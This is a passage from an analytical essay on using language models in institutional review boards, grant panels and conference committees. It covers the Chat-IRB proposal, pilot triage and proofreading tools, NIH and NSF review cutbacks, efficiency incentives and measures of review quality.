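# Automating institutional review: efficiency, human discretion and committee authority

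## Review committees and where language models enter their work

A review committee is a group that jointly judges submissions against a standard and whose decision binds the applicant or the institution. Universities and hospitals use these committees to decide which studies on people may go ahead, research funders use them to choose among grant applications, and academic conferences use them to select papers. Most of the work is reading application forms, study plans, consent forms and old correspondence. Since about 2023, some of the offices that serve these committees have tried using language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do parts of the reading. A few researchers want to hand over much more. Supporters expect faster and more consistent decisions, while critics worry that a committee that no longer does its own reading will sign decisions it has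 not really made.

The main case here is the institutional review board (IRB), the US name for a committee that must approve research on human participants before it starts. Elsewhere it is usually called a research ethics committee.

### Why IRBs exist and what US law asks of them

IRBs are a response to abuse. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *45 CFR 46 FAQs* traces their history to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a set of standards for a military tribunal to use in judging Nazi experiments on human beings. The most often cited American case is the Tuskegee study, in which the US government observed black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 without treating them or telling them what disease they had. In *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, Honeycutt and Weiss are hostile to much of what IRBs now do, but even they accept Tuskegee as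 a good reason for having them. In 1979 a national commission issued the Belmont Report, which set out three principles: respect for persons (people must consent), beneficence (benefits must be weighed against risks) and justice (burdens and benefits should fall fairly).

HHS based its regulations largely on that report. According to HHS, 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted the same core text in 1991, which is why people call it the Common Rule. It governs research that federal agencies support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the text hardly changed until a 2017 revision, which responded to the growth of research on stored data and tissue samples and which institutions had to follow from January 2019.

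The rule's membership section, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), requires each board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must come from a scientific field and at least one from outside science. At least one must be neither affiliated with the institution nor closely related to anyone who is. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may supply information about it but may not otherwise take part in its review. The board may invite specialists, but they cannot vote. The online edition, eCFR's *Basic HHS Policy for Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2026), still listed the same sections in June 2026.

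Unless a study qualifies for a faster track, the board must review it at a convened meeting. A majority of the members must be present, including at least one non-scientist, and a majority of those present must approve the study for it to pass. On a five-member board, two votes can therefore approve a study if only three members attend. The board can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. If it disapproves, it must give the researcher its reasons in writing and a chance to respond.

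Several of the tests a review board applies require judgement. For example, the board may waive informed consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare, and the research is not practicable without the waiver. The board has to judge what counts as practicable, because no checklist can determine it.

How much of this machinery a study meets depends on its track:

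- *Exempt* research falls into listed categories, such as many surveys and interviews, and mostly escapes IRB review. Some exempt categories still need a limited review, for instance to confirm that the researcher will protect participants' privacy.
- *Expedited* review covers listed kinds of research that pose no more than minimal risk, and minor changes to studies that already have approval. The chair or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks can do it alone. They hold all the board's powers except one: they may not disapprove. Under HHS's *Use of Expedited Review Procedures* (2003), the board must also have a way of keeping its other members informed of what goes through by this route.
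- *Full-board* review is the convened meeting with its quorum and its vote.

A study's review track determines who judges it. This may be one committee member, a group of members that includes a non-scientist, or, for most exempt research, no committee member. Even software that only sorts submissions into tracks therefore affects a central part of the process.

### Grant panels and programme committees

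A grant panel is a group of researchers, usually from outside the funding body, who assess applications for a limited pot of money. Commonly, two or three of them read each application closely and score it before the meeting. The panel then discusses the more promising applications and settles on scores or a ranking, which officials at the funder use to make awards, with some freedom to depart from it. Panels therefore have to compare applications, while an IRB does not, since approving one study takes nothing away from the next. Grant panels also face tighter rules on software than IRBs in at least one large case. The US National Institutes of Health, citing confidentiality, bars its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or prepare critiques, according to Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct*, a summary of federal guidance from August 2026.

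A conference programme committee selects the papers for an academic meeting. In computer science, where conferences are often the main place to publish, its decisions can shape careers. The programme chairs send each paper to several reviewers, who write reports and give scores, and authors can often reply. Senior members, often called area chairs, then weigh the reports and recommend acceptance or rejection, and the programme chairs make the final decisions. At the biggest conferences, the committee has thousands of members who never meet, and the joint judgement on each paper consists of a few messages among the handful who read it. Rejected authors can usually submit elsewhere, whereas researchers generally cannot run a study at their institution if its IRB rejects it.

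### One submission, from intake to determination

Suppose a sociologist plans online focus groups with nurses who have misused prescription drugs. Before submitting anything, she may wonder whether the study needs review, and software can already help her find out. Vanderbilt University's new board for social and behavioural research has 17 researchers on it. According to the university's *One year in, Vanderbilt's SBER IRB evolves with researcher feedback* (2026), the board processed 405 studies in its first year, and more than 400 researchers used an online tool to find out whether their work needed review and by which board. Vanderbilt does not describe the tool as a language model, and a fixed questionnaire could do the same job.

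*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the later stages. It proposes a language model built for IRB work and identifies the points at which a board could use it.

The sociologist's file first goes to the IRB's office staff, who check that it is complete. They make sure that she has attached the consent form and recruitment notice, and that the consent form describes the same procedures as the protocol (the detailed study plan). In the experience of Porsdam Mann and colleagues, poor applications delay review. The problems they list are missing details, documents that contradict each other, and jargon in material meant for participants. Software could flag all of these, and researchers could run the same check on their drafts.

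The next step is triage, which sorts submissions into tracks that receive more or less scrutiny. Triage requires judgment, as the focus groups illustrate. If the risk is minimal, one experienced member may be able to approve the study, but a nurse in the group might recognise a colleague, and word might reach an employer. Porsdam Mann and colleagues point out that risk in biomedical studies is often quantifiable, while the risk of reputational damage or a privacy breach is more subjective, and different boards can be expected to judge it differently. They would still have the model propose a track for each submission.

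In the Chat-IRB design, the model prepares the case for a human reviewer by writing a preliminary report. The report summarises the study's aims and methods, lists the ethical issues, cites relevant precedents and guidelines, and tentatively weighs the risks and benefits. The reviewer therefore starts with a convenient summary, but also with a tentative weighing that amounts to a first opinion on the question the board exists to answer.

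For decision support during the meeting, members could put questions to the model, which would search past decisions, guidelines and literature and return a report with citations. A consistency check would compare a proposed requirement with the board's past decisions and the institution's policies. For example, if the board was inclined to require individual interviews instead of group interviews, but had allowed similar group interviews before, the software would flag the departure and members would have to justify it or reconsider. This may make their judgement steadier or narrower. The same check could catch differences between the study the funder approved and the one submitted to the board.

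The last stage is the determination, a binding decision to approve the study, require changes or reject it. Software could draft the decision letter and could in principle make the decision, but Porsdam Mann and colleagues leave difficult judgement calls and final determinations to people, and the Common Rule gives the authority to an IRB, which it defines by its members. The board normally reviews full-board studies again at least once a year, and it must review proposed changes before the researcher makes them, so a study can go through parts of this sequence several times.

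### The Chat-IRB design

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a short word or a piece of one). This training gives it a general ability to summarise, compare and answer questions, but it also produces hallucinations, which are plausible statements with no basis in fact. An off-the-shelf model's training text typically includes plenty about research ethics in general but none of a given board's unpublished policies or past decisions. Chat-IRB is a plan for closing that gap with two techniques.

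*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. This changes some of the model's internal numbers, so that its answers lean towards the vocabulary and conventions of those texts. *Retrieval* leaves the model unchanged and supplies it with relevant passages from stored documents along with each question. To find them, the system converts each passage into a string of numbers that reflects its meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. When a policy changes, an office using retrieval can replace the document, while one using fine-tuning has to train the model again. Retrieval also lets a reviewer see which documents went into an answer.

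Porsdam Mann and colleagues set out six steps.

1. *Collect the data.* The board gathers the research-ethics literature, past protocols with their consent forms and advertisements, its own queries and decision letters, minutes, policies and the relevant law, and curates the lot for bias and confidentiality. This is harder than it sounds. The same paper complains that IRBs often document their reasoning badly and lack a searchable record of earlier decisions, so the boards most in need of help may have the least to train on.

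2. *Choose a base model.* The options are a commercial model or an open one that the institution can run on its own servers. Local servers keep sensitive files in house, and that matters: an application may name the clinic or tribal community that the published article will carefully leave out. But Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, warn that the expertise, computing and maintenance which local hosting demands can eat up the savings that motivated the project.

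3. *Fine-tune twice.* A first round on general regulations, best practice and literature yields a generic IRB model. A second round on the institution's own procedures and historical decisions adapts it to one board. In principle many boards could share the product of the first round and pay only for the second.

4. *Add retrieval* over past decisions, policies and guidelines, so that answers can draw on current documents.

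5. *Validate before use.* Evaluators test the model on benchmark tasks, and staff, members and lawyers judge its usefulness and fairness. They also compare its recommendations with what the board decided in similar past cases.

6. *Audit and retrain after launch.* The office regularly compares the model's initial output with the board's final decision, records where and why reviewers departed from it, and feeds the differences back into training. The technical name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's corrections or preferences steer what the model produces.

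The paper's own evidence reveals a weakness in the validation step. The paper reports that boards interpret the same rules very differently and put very similar studies on different tracks. If past decisions are that uneven, a model that matches them has learned the board's bad habits as well as its good ones. In *EthicAlly*, Grohmann (2025) writes that some social scientists suspect certain biomedical committees of bias against qualitative methods, and that a model trained on such a committee's decisions would carry the bias forward. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that training data can perpetuate blind spots and propose audits as the remedy.

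The audit's results may be hard to interpret, however, because board members may have read the model's report before deciding. If so, agreement between the report and the decision could mean either that the model was right or that the members followed it. A board could avoid this problem by deciding a sample of cases without seeing the report. The six steps do not include this, but adding it would take little effort.

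A common complaint about language models is that nobody can see how they reach their answers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues hope that reasoning models will do much to address this, because they write out intermediate steps before answering, which reviewers could inspect. However, Grohmann cites research which found that the displayed steps do not always match the processing that produced the answer. Retrieval is therefore more reliable support, since a reviewer can at least open the cited policy and check it.

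Chat-IRB is still a design. The paper presents no working system or test results, and it ends by calling for pilot studies. Its argument that a specialised model would be more accurate than a general one is reasonable but untested.

### What offices and applicants already use

The documented uses are much more modest than the design. The best-described use in an IRB office is at the University of Texas at Arlington, whose head of regulatory services presented it in April 2024. Morningstar reports in *AI & IRB Administration* that the office handles about 700 submissions a year with three full-time specialists and a half-time coordinator. The office tracked pending work in a spreadsheet called the Workflow. The coordinator typed in each protocol by hand, and the specialists picked their cases from the list and worked out the review category as they read.

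In December 2023 the office began a trial with Microsoft and the firm Infused Innovations. One part of the project filled in the spreadsheet automatically whenever a protocol arrived. The other used AI to scan the protocol and predict which of five categories it belonged in: exempt, expedited, full board, or one of two "flex" categories that Arlington uses for studies outside federal funding and drug regulation. IRB staff wrote the conditions for these predictions. One condition assigns a study to the full board if the applicant has ticked "greater than minimal risk" on the form and federal rules apply. This prediction depends on the applicant's own view of the risk, which is part of what an IRB is supposed to check.

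After three rounds of adjustment, the predictions were 69% accurate. Morningstar does not break down the errors, which matters because a harmless survey sent to the full board wastes time, while a risky study marked exempt may never reach a committee member. The figure also comes from early 2024 models, so it is a poor guide to how accurate a current model would be. The hoped-for saving on data entry was 50 minutes to more than three hours a day, assuming 10 to 20 entries daily at 5 to 10 minutes each. But 700 submissions a year is only about three per working day, so the estimate holds only if the spreadsheet also includes many other items, such as amendments and renewals. At the time of the talk, the trial was complete and the office was still planning the move to live use, so the slides do not support describing Arlington as a running system, as people sometimes do.

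Northeastern University offers clearer evidence of routine use. In November 2025, *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* placed the boards' own use of AI in the near future. A month later, Northeastern's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* (2025) stated that the university's ethics office was using AI platforms daily to help draft feedback and other materials. The post also gives researchers prompts, including one for a "pre-review" of the whole application, which it warns is especially prone to hallucination. It tells them not to let AI replace human risk assessment. The office's stated policy is therefore to use AI for wording but not for judging risk.

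The University of California, San Francisco has worked with Huron, the company behind its IRB software, to build a proof of concept that validates determinations, automates checklists and flags compliance gaps in studies under the Food and Drug Administration's rules. According to *AI your IRB* (Tecklenburg, 2025), the eventual aim is to review the entire application before the researcher submits it.

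Commercial IRBs, which review studies for a fee, make larger claims. Univo IRB claimed in a September 2025 press release that its platform builds AI into the review workflow, with "unparalleled speed and quality of administrative tasks". Another commercial board, WCG, reports in its *Technology Focus* that it has Microsoft's Copilot assistant available and has explored using it for consent forms. In *Ensuring Quality and Reducing Risk in Ethical Review* (2026), WCG also claims shorter entry times and faster review cycles for its new submission system, but this claim concerns digital paperwork and is not evidence about language models. Universities that cede review to commercial boards also accept whatever software those boards use. UC Davis, for instance, has ceded review of some studies to WCG, and its *IRB News July 2026* (2026) announces WCG training for the university's researchers and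 study teams on the submission system for those studies.

Other tools serve only the applicant. Appalachian State University's IRB office launched one in June 2025. A researcher uploads a draft application and gets comments on inconsistencies, clarity and whether the study might qualify as exempt. The university's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool* (2025) states that the tool does not replace official review. Chatbots developed outside institutions also offer to help with IRB paperwork, but there is little reason to trust them so far. Hosseini and colleagues cite a preliminary review of 42 of these chatbots by Kwon and colleagues, who found that only four had any training specific to IRB work, and that one of those four was trained on a single consent form. Only five of the 42 could describe an IRB's role, the kinds of research it reviews and the standard consent requirements.

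EthicAlly is a more careful attempt, and its developer, Grohmann, is open about its limits. Grohmann built it at the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, a publicly funded research institution in Austria, to review proposals in the social sciences and humanities, but not clinical research. The researcher enters a field, a country and a proposal on a web page, which sends them with structured instructions to a commercial language model (Claude Sonnet 4 in the prototype). The model checks the proposal against principles that every study must meet, such as informed consent and confidentiality, and others that apply only in some settings, such as cultural sensitivity or care with traumatised participants. After 30 to 60 seconds, the researcher receives a report of the results, ending with a risk score from 1 to 5 and suggestions for fixing the problems.

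Grohmann, who also heads the institution's ethics committee, rules out using the system to automate committee review. If a model's mistake led to serious harm, it might be unclear who was responsible, and members might stop thinking hard about cases that software had already assessed. The hope is that better applications will indirectly reduce the committee's workload.

An EthicAlly report is similar in content to the preliminary report in the Chat-IRB design, but it goes to the researcher rather than the committee. The sociologist with her focus groups can ignore a risk score of 4 without the committee ever knowing about it. But Austrian law does not require ethics review for social science, and many researchers in Austria have no committee within easy reach, though Grohmann's own accepts outside applicants. Users are told on the site always to seek advice from a committee or its equivalent,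 but the report may be the only review a study gets if they don't.

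## Efficiency pressure and what it does to review

"Efficiency" in a review office can mean at least four things. Applicants want shorter waits, funders want a lower cost per file, managers with a backlog want each reviewer to get through more files, and people affected by the decisions want better ones from the hours reviewers put in. Software that catches a missing consent form before anyone opens the file could help with all four. But these goals can conflict. An office can shorten waits by hiring, which raises costs, or get more files out of its reviewers by asking for two readings of each instead of three, which may make decisions worse. Efficiency pressure focuses mostly on waiting times, cost and output, because an office can count those.

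### Why a nearly full office is slow

A simple queue helps to explain why the pressure can build so suddenly. Treat the office as a single desk that takes files in order. Files arrive at random, some take much longer than others, and on average the desk can finish more than arrive. In the standard model, the average time from a file's arrival to its decision is

time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

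with both rates in files per month. For an office that can handle 100 files a month, this gives:

| Arrivals per month | Average time in system |
|---|---|
| 90 | 3 days |
| 95 | 6 days |
| 98 | 15 days |
| 99 | 30 days |

From the top row to the bottom, arrivals rise by a tenth and the wait grows tenfold. The desk sits idle when no file is waiting, and it cannot recover that time when ten files arrive together. At 100 arrivals or more, the formula no longer applies and the backlog keeps growing.

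The same arithmetic makes it tempting to review files less thoroughly. With 98 files arriving a month, raising capacity from 100 to 102 halves the wait, from 15 days to seven and a half. If a file takes five hours to review, spending six minutes less on each one would add that capacity. Everyone notices the shorter wait, but probably not the slightly shorter reviews. If submissions then rise by another two a month, the wait returns to 15 days, and the office can cut review time again.

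The exact numbers of days do not apply to a real board, which has several reviewers, meets on a schedule, and sends files back to researchers with questions. But spare capacity still keeps waits short, even though it looks like waste in a budget.

### NIH: fewer applications reach discussion

In the autumn of 2025, a 43-day US government shutdown hit the National Institutes of Health (NIH) at the height of its review cycle. Reed (2025), in *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*, counted over 370 cancelled meetings, involving more than 11,000 reviewers and more than 24,000 applications. Reed was then acting director of the Center for Scientific Review, the NIH unit that runs the review panels. In May 2026 the next acting director, Jacobson (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, put the first wave of cancellations at 379 meetings and 27,000 applications, and the eventual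 total at more than 500 meetings.

NIH decided against skipping a round and instead made room by having panels discuss fewer applications. A panel normally discusses about the top half of its applications, but under the emergency rules it discusses only the top 30 to 35%. It labels the middle third "competitive but not discussed" and the lowest third "not competitive and not discussed". NIH's institutes then consider both the top and the middle third for funding. According to Reed, the change would let nearly all meetings finish within a day.

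Each application still gets written critiques from three assigned reviewers, but the committee does not discuss the middle third. According to NIH's *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review* (2026), these applicants get no discussion summary or overall score, although programme staff may still recommend them for funding. NIH concedes on the same page that strong applications may fall below the cut. Committees have therefore never discussed about half of the applications that the institutes now consider. How much is lost depends on what discussion adds to separate opinions, which is covered in the section on joint judgement.

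Reed told applicants that their chances of funding were unaffected. That may well be true on average, since the budget largely determines how many applications are funded, but it is much less clear that the same ones will be.

The changes were due to end with the May 2026 round. In April, NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extended them to the October round, still citing the missed meetings. On 8 September, a second notice under the same title extended them to January 2027, this time because of growing application volume rather than a one-off emergency. NIH already had more than 35,000 applications under review for that round, above the previous record of 33,640, and small-business applications were still to come.

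Jacobson calls the modifications "highly effective", but the evidence is about throughput. Within two weeks of reopening, the Center had rescheduled 567 meetings, and it later completed the delayed round. Jacobson lists evaluating the changes' practical effects as longer-term work.

NIH also moved all review into the Center by June 2025. Until then, the Center reviewed 77% of applications, while 23 institute branches handled the rest with roughly half of the review staff. Jacobson points to much lower costs per application at the Center, but also notes that it handled most standard research grants, while the institutes handled most training grants and large multi-part projects. 27 UNIHTED's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, which opposes the move, accepts that institute reviews took considerably more staff time and argues that complex applications needed it. The Center's lower average cost does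 not settle that argument, because some of the gap may reflect harder files at the institutes. Jacobson's case that quality has stayed high rests on keeping the same reviewers, staff and training, which are good reasons for optimism but do not measure quality.

### NSF: two reviews and an optional panel

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, lost 18.3% of its workforce between September 2024 and October 2025, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026). Its chief management officer told its governing board in February 2026 that the remaining staff of about 1,300 was too small. NSF's staff memorandum *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (1 December 2025) cites the smaller workforce and the shutdown backlog as reasons for changing the rules.

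The memorandum lowered the minimum number of reviews from three to two. Programme officers, the NSF staff who run each competition, could already go below three with a written justification, which they no longer need. One of the two reviews may come from inside NSF, but only in "rare circumstances" when requests to outside reviewers have failed. The public version released a week later, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), also lets NSF staff supply one of the reviews but omits that condition. In August 2026 NSF still listed the notice among the changes to its current guide.

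Panels remain, but programme officers have more freedom to bypass them. Officers could already reject low-scoring proposals without a panel discussion, and the memorandum strongly encourages them to do so. It also announced that they would be able to recommend awards without one. NSF withdrew the provision that let panellists ask to discuss a proposal that the programme officer had set aside. This smaller change may matter more, because panellists can no longer use that provision to correct a bad triage decision. The memorandum also tells staff to use automated tools as much as they can, especially those that identify proposals to return without review. People still make the decisions, but software helps choose which proposals they consider.

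NSF can defend this because its programme officers are generally experts, and an expert with two good reviews may judge better than a tired panel with four hasty ones. In *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), the National Science Board, which governs NSF, calls competition with expert review the best method of awarding funds, and also wants programme directors to have more power over decisions. But programme officers may not keep the power that panels lose. Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, describes a draft under which senior leadership would review funding recommendations.

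An IRB could not directly copy the NIH or NSF changes, because full-board studies have to go to a convened meeting. Under pressure, it would have to save time in other ways, such as reviewing more studies on the expedited track or spending fewer minutes on each study at the meeting. Neither needs a rule change, so neither would produce a public notice as the agencies' changes did.

### What offices measure

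In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Suppose a reviewer divides effort between speed, *s*, and care, *c*. The office can see speed but not care, so it rewards speed at a rate *a*. Effort is tiring whichever task it goes to. The reviewer's payoff is

*a* × *s* − *C*(*s* + *c*)

where *C* is the cost of total effort. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people are happy to work up to a point without a bonus. If *a* is zero, the reviewer does a comfortable amount of work and has no reason to resist whatever split between speed and care the office asks for. If *a* is even slightly above zero, moving an hour from care to speed earns something and costs nothing, so the reviewer moves every hour. Where a careless review is worthless, the office does best to offer no reward for speed at all,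 even though it can measure speed perfectly.

Real reviewers have consciences, and if they also get satisfaction from careful work, a reward for speed reduces their care but does not eliminate it. IRB staff do not normally earn a bonus for each day saved, but a dean's complaints or a published league table can act like a weak version of the reward *a*, and IRBs mainly publish review times.

Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) gives a median of 22 days for full-board studies in the third quarter of 2026, five for expedited and seven for exempt. The full-board median covers nine studies, which took from one to 109 days. Virginia Commonwealth University's *HRPP Metrics for January* (2026) charts the number of submissions and the median days for each type of review. Mount Sinai's *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025* marks a fall of more than two days green and a rise of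 more than two days red. Its average for new full-board studies rose from 85 days to 93, so it was marked red, although almost all of the increase arose outside the ethics office, with sponsors, study teams and other reviews. The dashboard would also have marked the increase red if the board had spent the extra week reviewing risky trials more carefully.

Boston University tries to measure more than review time by asking investigators whether the board focused appropriately on protecting participants. In the first half of 2026, 88% strongly agreed. But the board is supposed to check investigators, and they are poorly placed to notice a risk that both they and the board overlooked. Neither Boston University nor Mount Sinai reports alongside these figures how many problems its reviewers caught or missed.

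There is still reason to report turnaround times, because delay does harm. Joel Seah, a co-author of the Chat-IRB paper, points out in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* that a late approval pushes back recruitment and data collection and can lead investigators to rush a study. Holmström and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in different jobs. An IRB could time its intake checks but not the work of the members who weigh risks. It could also make the care taken in review a little easier to observe by having a second group re-review a small sample of approved studies without knowing the first decision.

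### Commercial boards

The incentive to review quickly is strongest for commercial IRBs. A trial sponsor chooses and pays the board, and can see how long a review took but not easily how careful it was. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports critics' concern that such boards could put efficiency ahead of thoroughness. Seah expects them to be the first to build generative AI into reviews, because they have the means to do it quickly. Univo IRB promotes speed in its advertising, claiming that early adopters cut average turnaround by "up to 60%". That claim would be true even if only one adopter achieved that reduction.

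WCG's reply is that customers can have both speed and quality. In *Next-Gen IRB Review Is Here* (2025), the company calls itself the market leader in "speed, agility, and quality". WCG's *The Use of AI in Consent Form Development* says it is critical to balance new technology with human verification. Advarra, another commercial board, takes a similar position in *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight*, which quotes the researcher Daniel Eisenman, who wants humans to remain the final decision-makers. WCG's reply is plausible up to a point, since a complete and legible file is quicker to review and easier to review well. But the gains that WCG reports for its submission system are all in speed or paperwork.

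One of WCG's policy changes shows how a turnaround figure can improve without anyone reviewing faster. UCLA (2025) told its researchers in September that WCG would hold incomplete submissions for less time before withdrawing them. Study teams could resubmit once they had the missing information, but they might have to pay a fee for the withdrawal. WCG gave sensible reasons, including more current information and more room for urgent safety matters, but it also listed faster turnaround. If the clock restarts when a team resubmits, the average turnaround time drops even if researchers wait as long as before.

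University boards have incentives too, since their universities earn grant income from the studies they approve. A commercial board also has a great deal to lose from a scandal. A direct comparison would help, with the same protocols going through both kinds of board and independent reviewers judging the results blind. Until someone does that, the criticism of commercial boards rests on a reasonable inference from their incentives rather than on findings about their reviews.

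### Does automation free reviewers for hard cases?

The most common argument for automation in IRB offices is that it would free people for more important work. Brian Earp, another of the Chat-IRB authors, argues in *Ethical Controversy* that software could flag missing information and obvious errors so that human reviewers can concentrate on the tougher ethical questions. For this to work, the software has to save time, the committee has to keep the time saved, and someone has to know which cases are hard.

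Software probably saves time, though less than it first appears. Suppose that sorting a file into a review track takes 30 minutes by hand, checking the software's suggestion takes 10, and a wrong suggestion means sorting the file from scratch. At the 69% accuracy of the Arlington trial, the average saving is 30 − 10 − (0.31 × 30), or about 11 minutes. At 95% accuracy, which a current model might manage, the saving is 18.5 minutes, and the office saves the full 30 only if it stops checking.

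Whether researchers notice a faster ethics office depends on what share of the total time their files spend there. At Mount Sinai, a new full-board study spent an average of 44 days with the ethics office, including committee review, and 49 days elsewhere. Halving the office's time would cut the total from 93 days to 71. At Boston University, the median full-board study spent 21 days in the IRB office and one day with the investigator, so researchers would notice a faster office almost at once.

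The committee seems less likely to keep the time saved. An institution can use it to discuss difficult studies for longer, but it can also use it to shorten waits, take more submissions or cut its payroll. The funding agencies' recent record is discouraging, because neither NSF nor NIH gave the time back to its panels. NSF lost staff and then trimmed its reviews to fit the people who were left. At NIH, shorter discussion lists first helped to clear a backlog and then helped the agency absorb a record number of applications.

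The time saved may also be that of people who don't do the reviewing. Arlington's system was hoped to reduce a coordinator's typing, but that would not give board members another hour to think about a trial. Saved time is easier to shift to review in the tiny offices Seah describes, some of which consist of one person who does both kinds of work. But an institution that funds a one-person office may well treat the saving as a reason not to hire a second person. A committee that wants the time would have to claim it in advance, perhaps with minimum reading times of the kind discussed under decision rights.

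The weakest point is the assumption that someone can tell which cases are hard. In *Ethical Controversy*, Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, who directs regulatory affairs at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research, calls intake classification a low-risk job for AI, but warns that AI could miss ethical problems in novel or complex protocols. These two views are hard to reconcile, because classification at intake largely decides whether anyone treats a protocol as complex. If 35 of 700 submissions a year (about Arlington's load) are hard and the software flags 80% of those 35, seven hard cases end up among hundreds of easy ones. Those seven then get less attention than they would have before, because the reviewers have moved their time elsewhere.

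Routine checking is also one way reviewers discover that a case is hard. A mismatch between the consent form and the protocol may be a typing error, or it may be the first sign that the researcher has not worked out what participants are agreeing to. A reviewer who has read both documents can often tell which. Seah told *Science* that Chat-IRB could take over "more mundane matters", but in a later comment on the proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, he asks whether there might be good reasons for the model to help with substantial ones too. If so, the division of work between the software and the committee is not stable enough to support the freed-time argument.

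The argument can hold for an office that checks the software's output, protects the hours saved and regularly has people read a sample of the "easy" pile in full. Those precautions take time, so the offices under the most pressure are the least likely to adopt them.

### Applicants use the software too

The analysis so far assumes that the number and type of submissions stay the same. But applicants also have language models, and a tool that makes applications easier to write can lead to more of them. In the queue above, going from 98 to 99 files a month doubles the wait. Conferences already know the problem, and AAAI-26, a large AI meeting, had a surge of submissions. NIH does not say how much of its record volume is due to AI.

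The best evidence on how applicants' use of AI affects funding comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. Qian, Wen and colleagues obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals to NIH and NSF from two large US universities, including rejected ones, and added some 131,000 public award abstracts. To estimate AI use, they compared the words in each abstract with those in human-written abstracts from 2021 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those 2021 abstracts. Signs of AI use rose sharply from 2023. The abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI text and another with around 10 to 15%.

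The researchers then measured each abstract's distinctiveness, meaning how far its content was from what the same agency had funded the year before. They compared each investigator only with themselves, so general differences between people who like AI and people who do not cannot explain the results. Going from low to high AI use (the 25th to the 75th percentile) was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points among NSF awards and about four among NIH awards. The same increase was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher at NIH, but with no significant difference at NSF. NIH grants with more AI use produced about 5% more publications, but not significantly more highly cited ones.

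Qian and colleagues tested whether AI makes everyone's prose sound alike while the ideas stay as varied as before. They had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 and measured them again. The scores barely changed, which suggests that the projects themselves are closer to recently funded work. This doesn't show that AI is the cause, because researchers may use AI more often for their safer projects, as Qian and colleagues point out, and the study measured only abstracts. The study therefore can't fully support the Times Higher Education headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

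Still, the finding is a problem for panels with less time. If more applications arrive and more of them resemble last year's winners, panels need more discussion to tell them apart, and NIH now has less of it. The emergency rules cannot have caused the funding advantage at NIH, since the study's proposals had start dates between 2023 and 2025 and the rules came in at the end of that period. NIH could use its own data to check whether shorter discussion lists will increase the advantage.

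The study is only indirect evidence about IRBs, which do not rank applications and may even find a familiar design easier to review. The risk for IRBs is that polished text hides a lack of thought. Thomas Harter, who chairs the IRB at Emplify Health-Gundersen, says in *Ethical Controversy* that his board began to suspect AI because some protocols did not follow the expected format or did not sound right. Better models will leave fewer such clues. Even before AI, according to Harter, investigators tended to assume that the board would catch their mistakes, while the board assumed that the investigator had made sure the science was sound. His board has added questions about AI use to its application form, which will help only if applicants answer them honestly.

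## Review quality and how automated reviews compare

IRBs mostly publish how long their reviews take, which does not help anyone decide whether software makes the reviews better. That requires a definition of a good review. A single mark hides too much, because a review can be excellent in one respect and useless in another. Review quality has at least six parts:

- *Faults found.* The share of a submission's real problems that the review identifies. Statisticians call this recall.
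- *False alarms.* Objections that are mistaken. The share of objections that are sound is the review's precision.
- *Sense of which faults matter.* A good review puts a danger to participants ahead of a typing error.
- *Consistency.* Similar submissions get similar treatment, and the same submission would get the same treatment twice.
- *Fit to local circumstances.* The review takes account of the place, the institution and the people the study will recruit.
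- *Usefulness to the applicant.* The applicant can tell what is wrong and what would fix it.

Suppose the protocol for the nurses' focus groups has ten real faults. One reviewer raises six points, five of them sound, which gives a recall of 50% and a precision of 83%. Another raises 36 points, nine of them sound, which gives a higher recall of 90% but a precision of only 25%, and the sociologist has to work through 27 mistaken objections. If the one fault the second reviewer missed is the risk of a nurse recognising a colleague, and the first reviewer caught it, the first review protects the nurses better despite its lower recall.

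Consistency is the easiest part of review quality to measure because nobody has to know the right answer, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that a review is correct. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times to list the benefits to participants described in a Japanese research protocol. With an ordinary prompt, the model listed three to eight benefits. With customised instructions that specified which sections to read, what to extract and how to set it out, it listed the same two every time: closer follow-up and more treatment options. If the protocol had mentioned a third benefit in a section the instructions left out, they could have produced the same incomplete list ten times. The two-item list may well have been the better one, since the longer lists included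 items such as the protection of personal information, which is not really a benefit of taking part, but someone would have to read the protocol to confirm that.

Adding more raters does not get around the problem. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* recommends averaging a model's rating with human ones, citing the Spearman–Brown formula. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* comparable raters is

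*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

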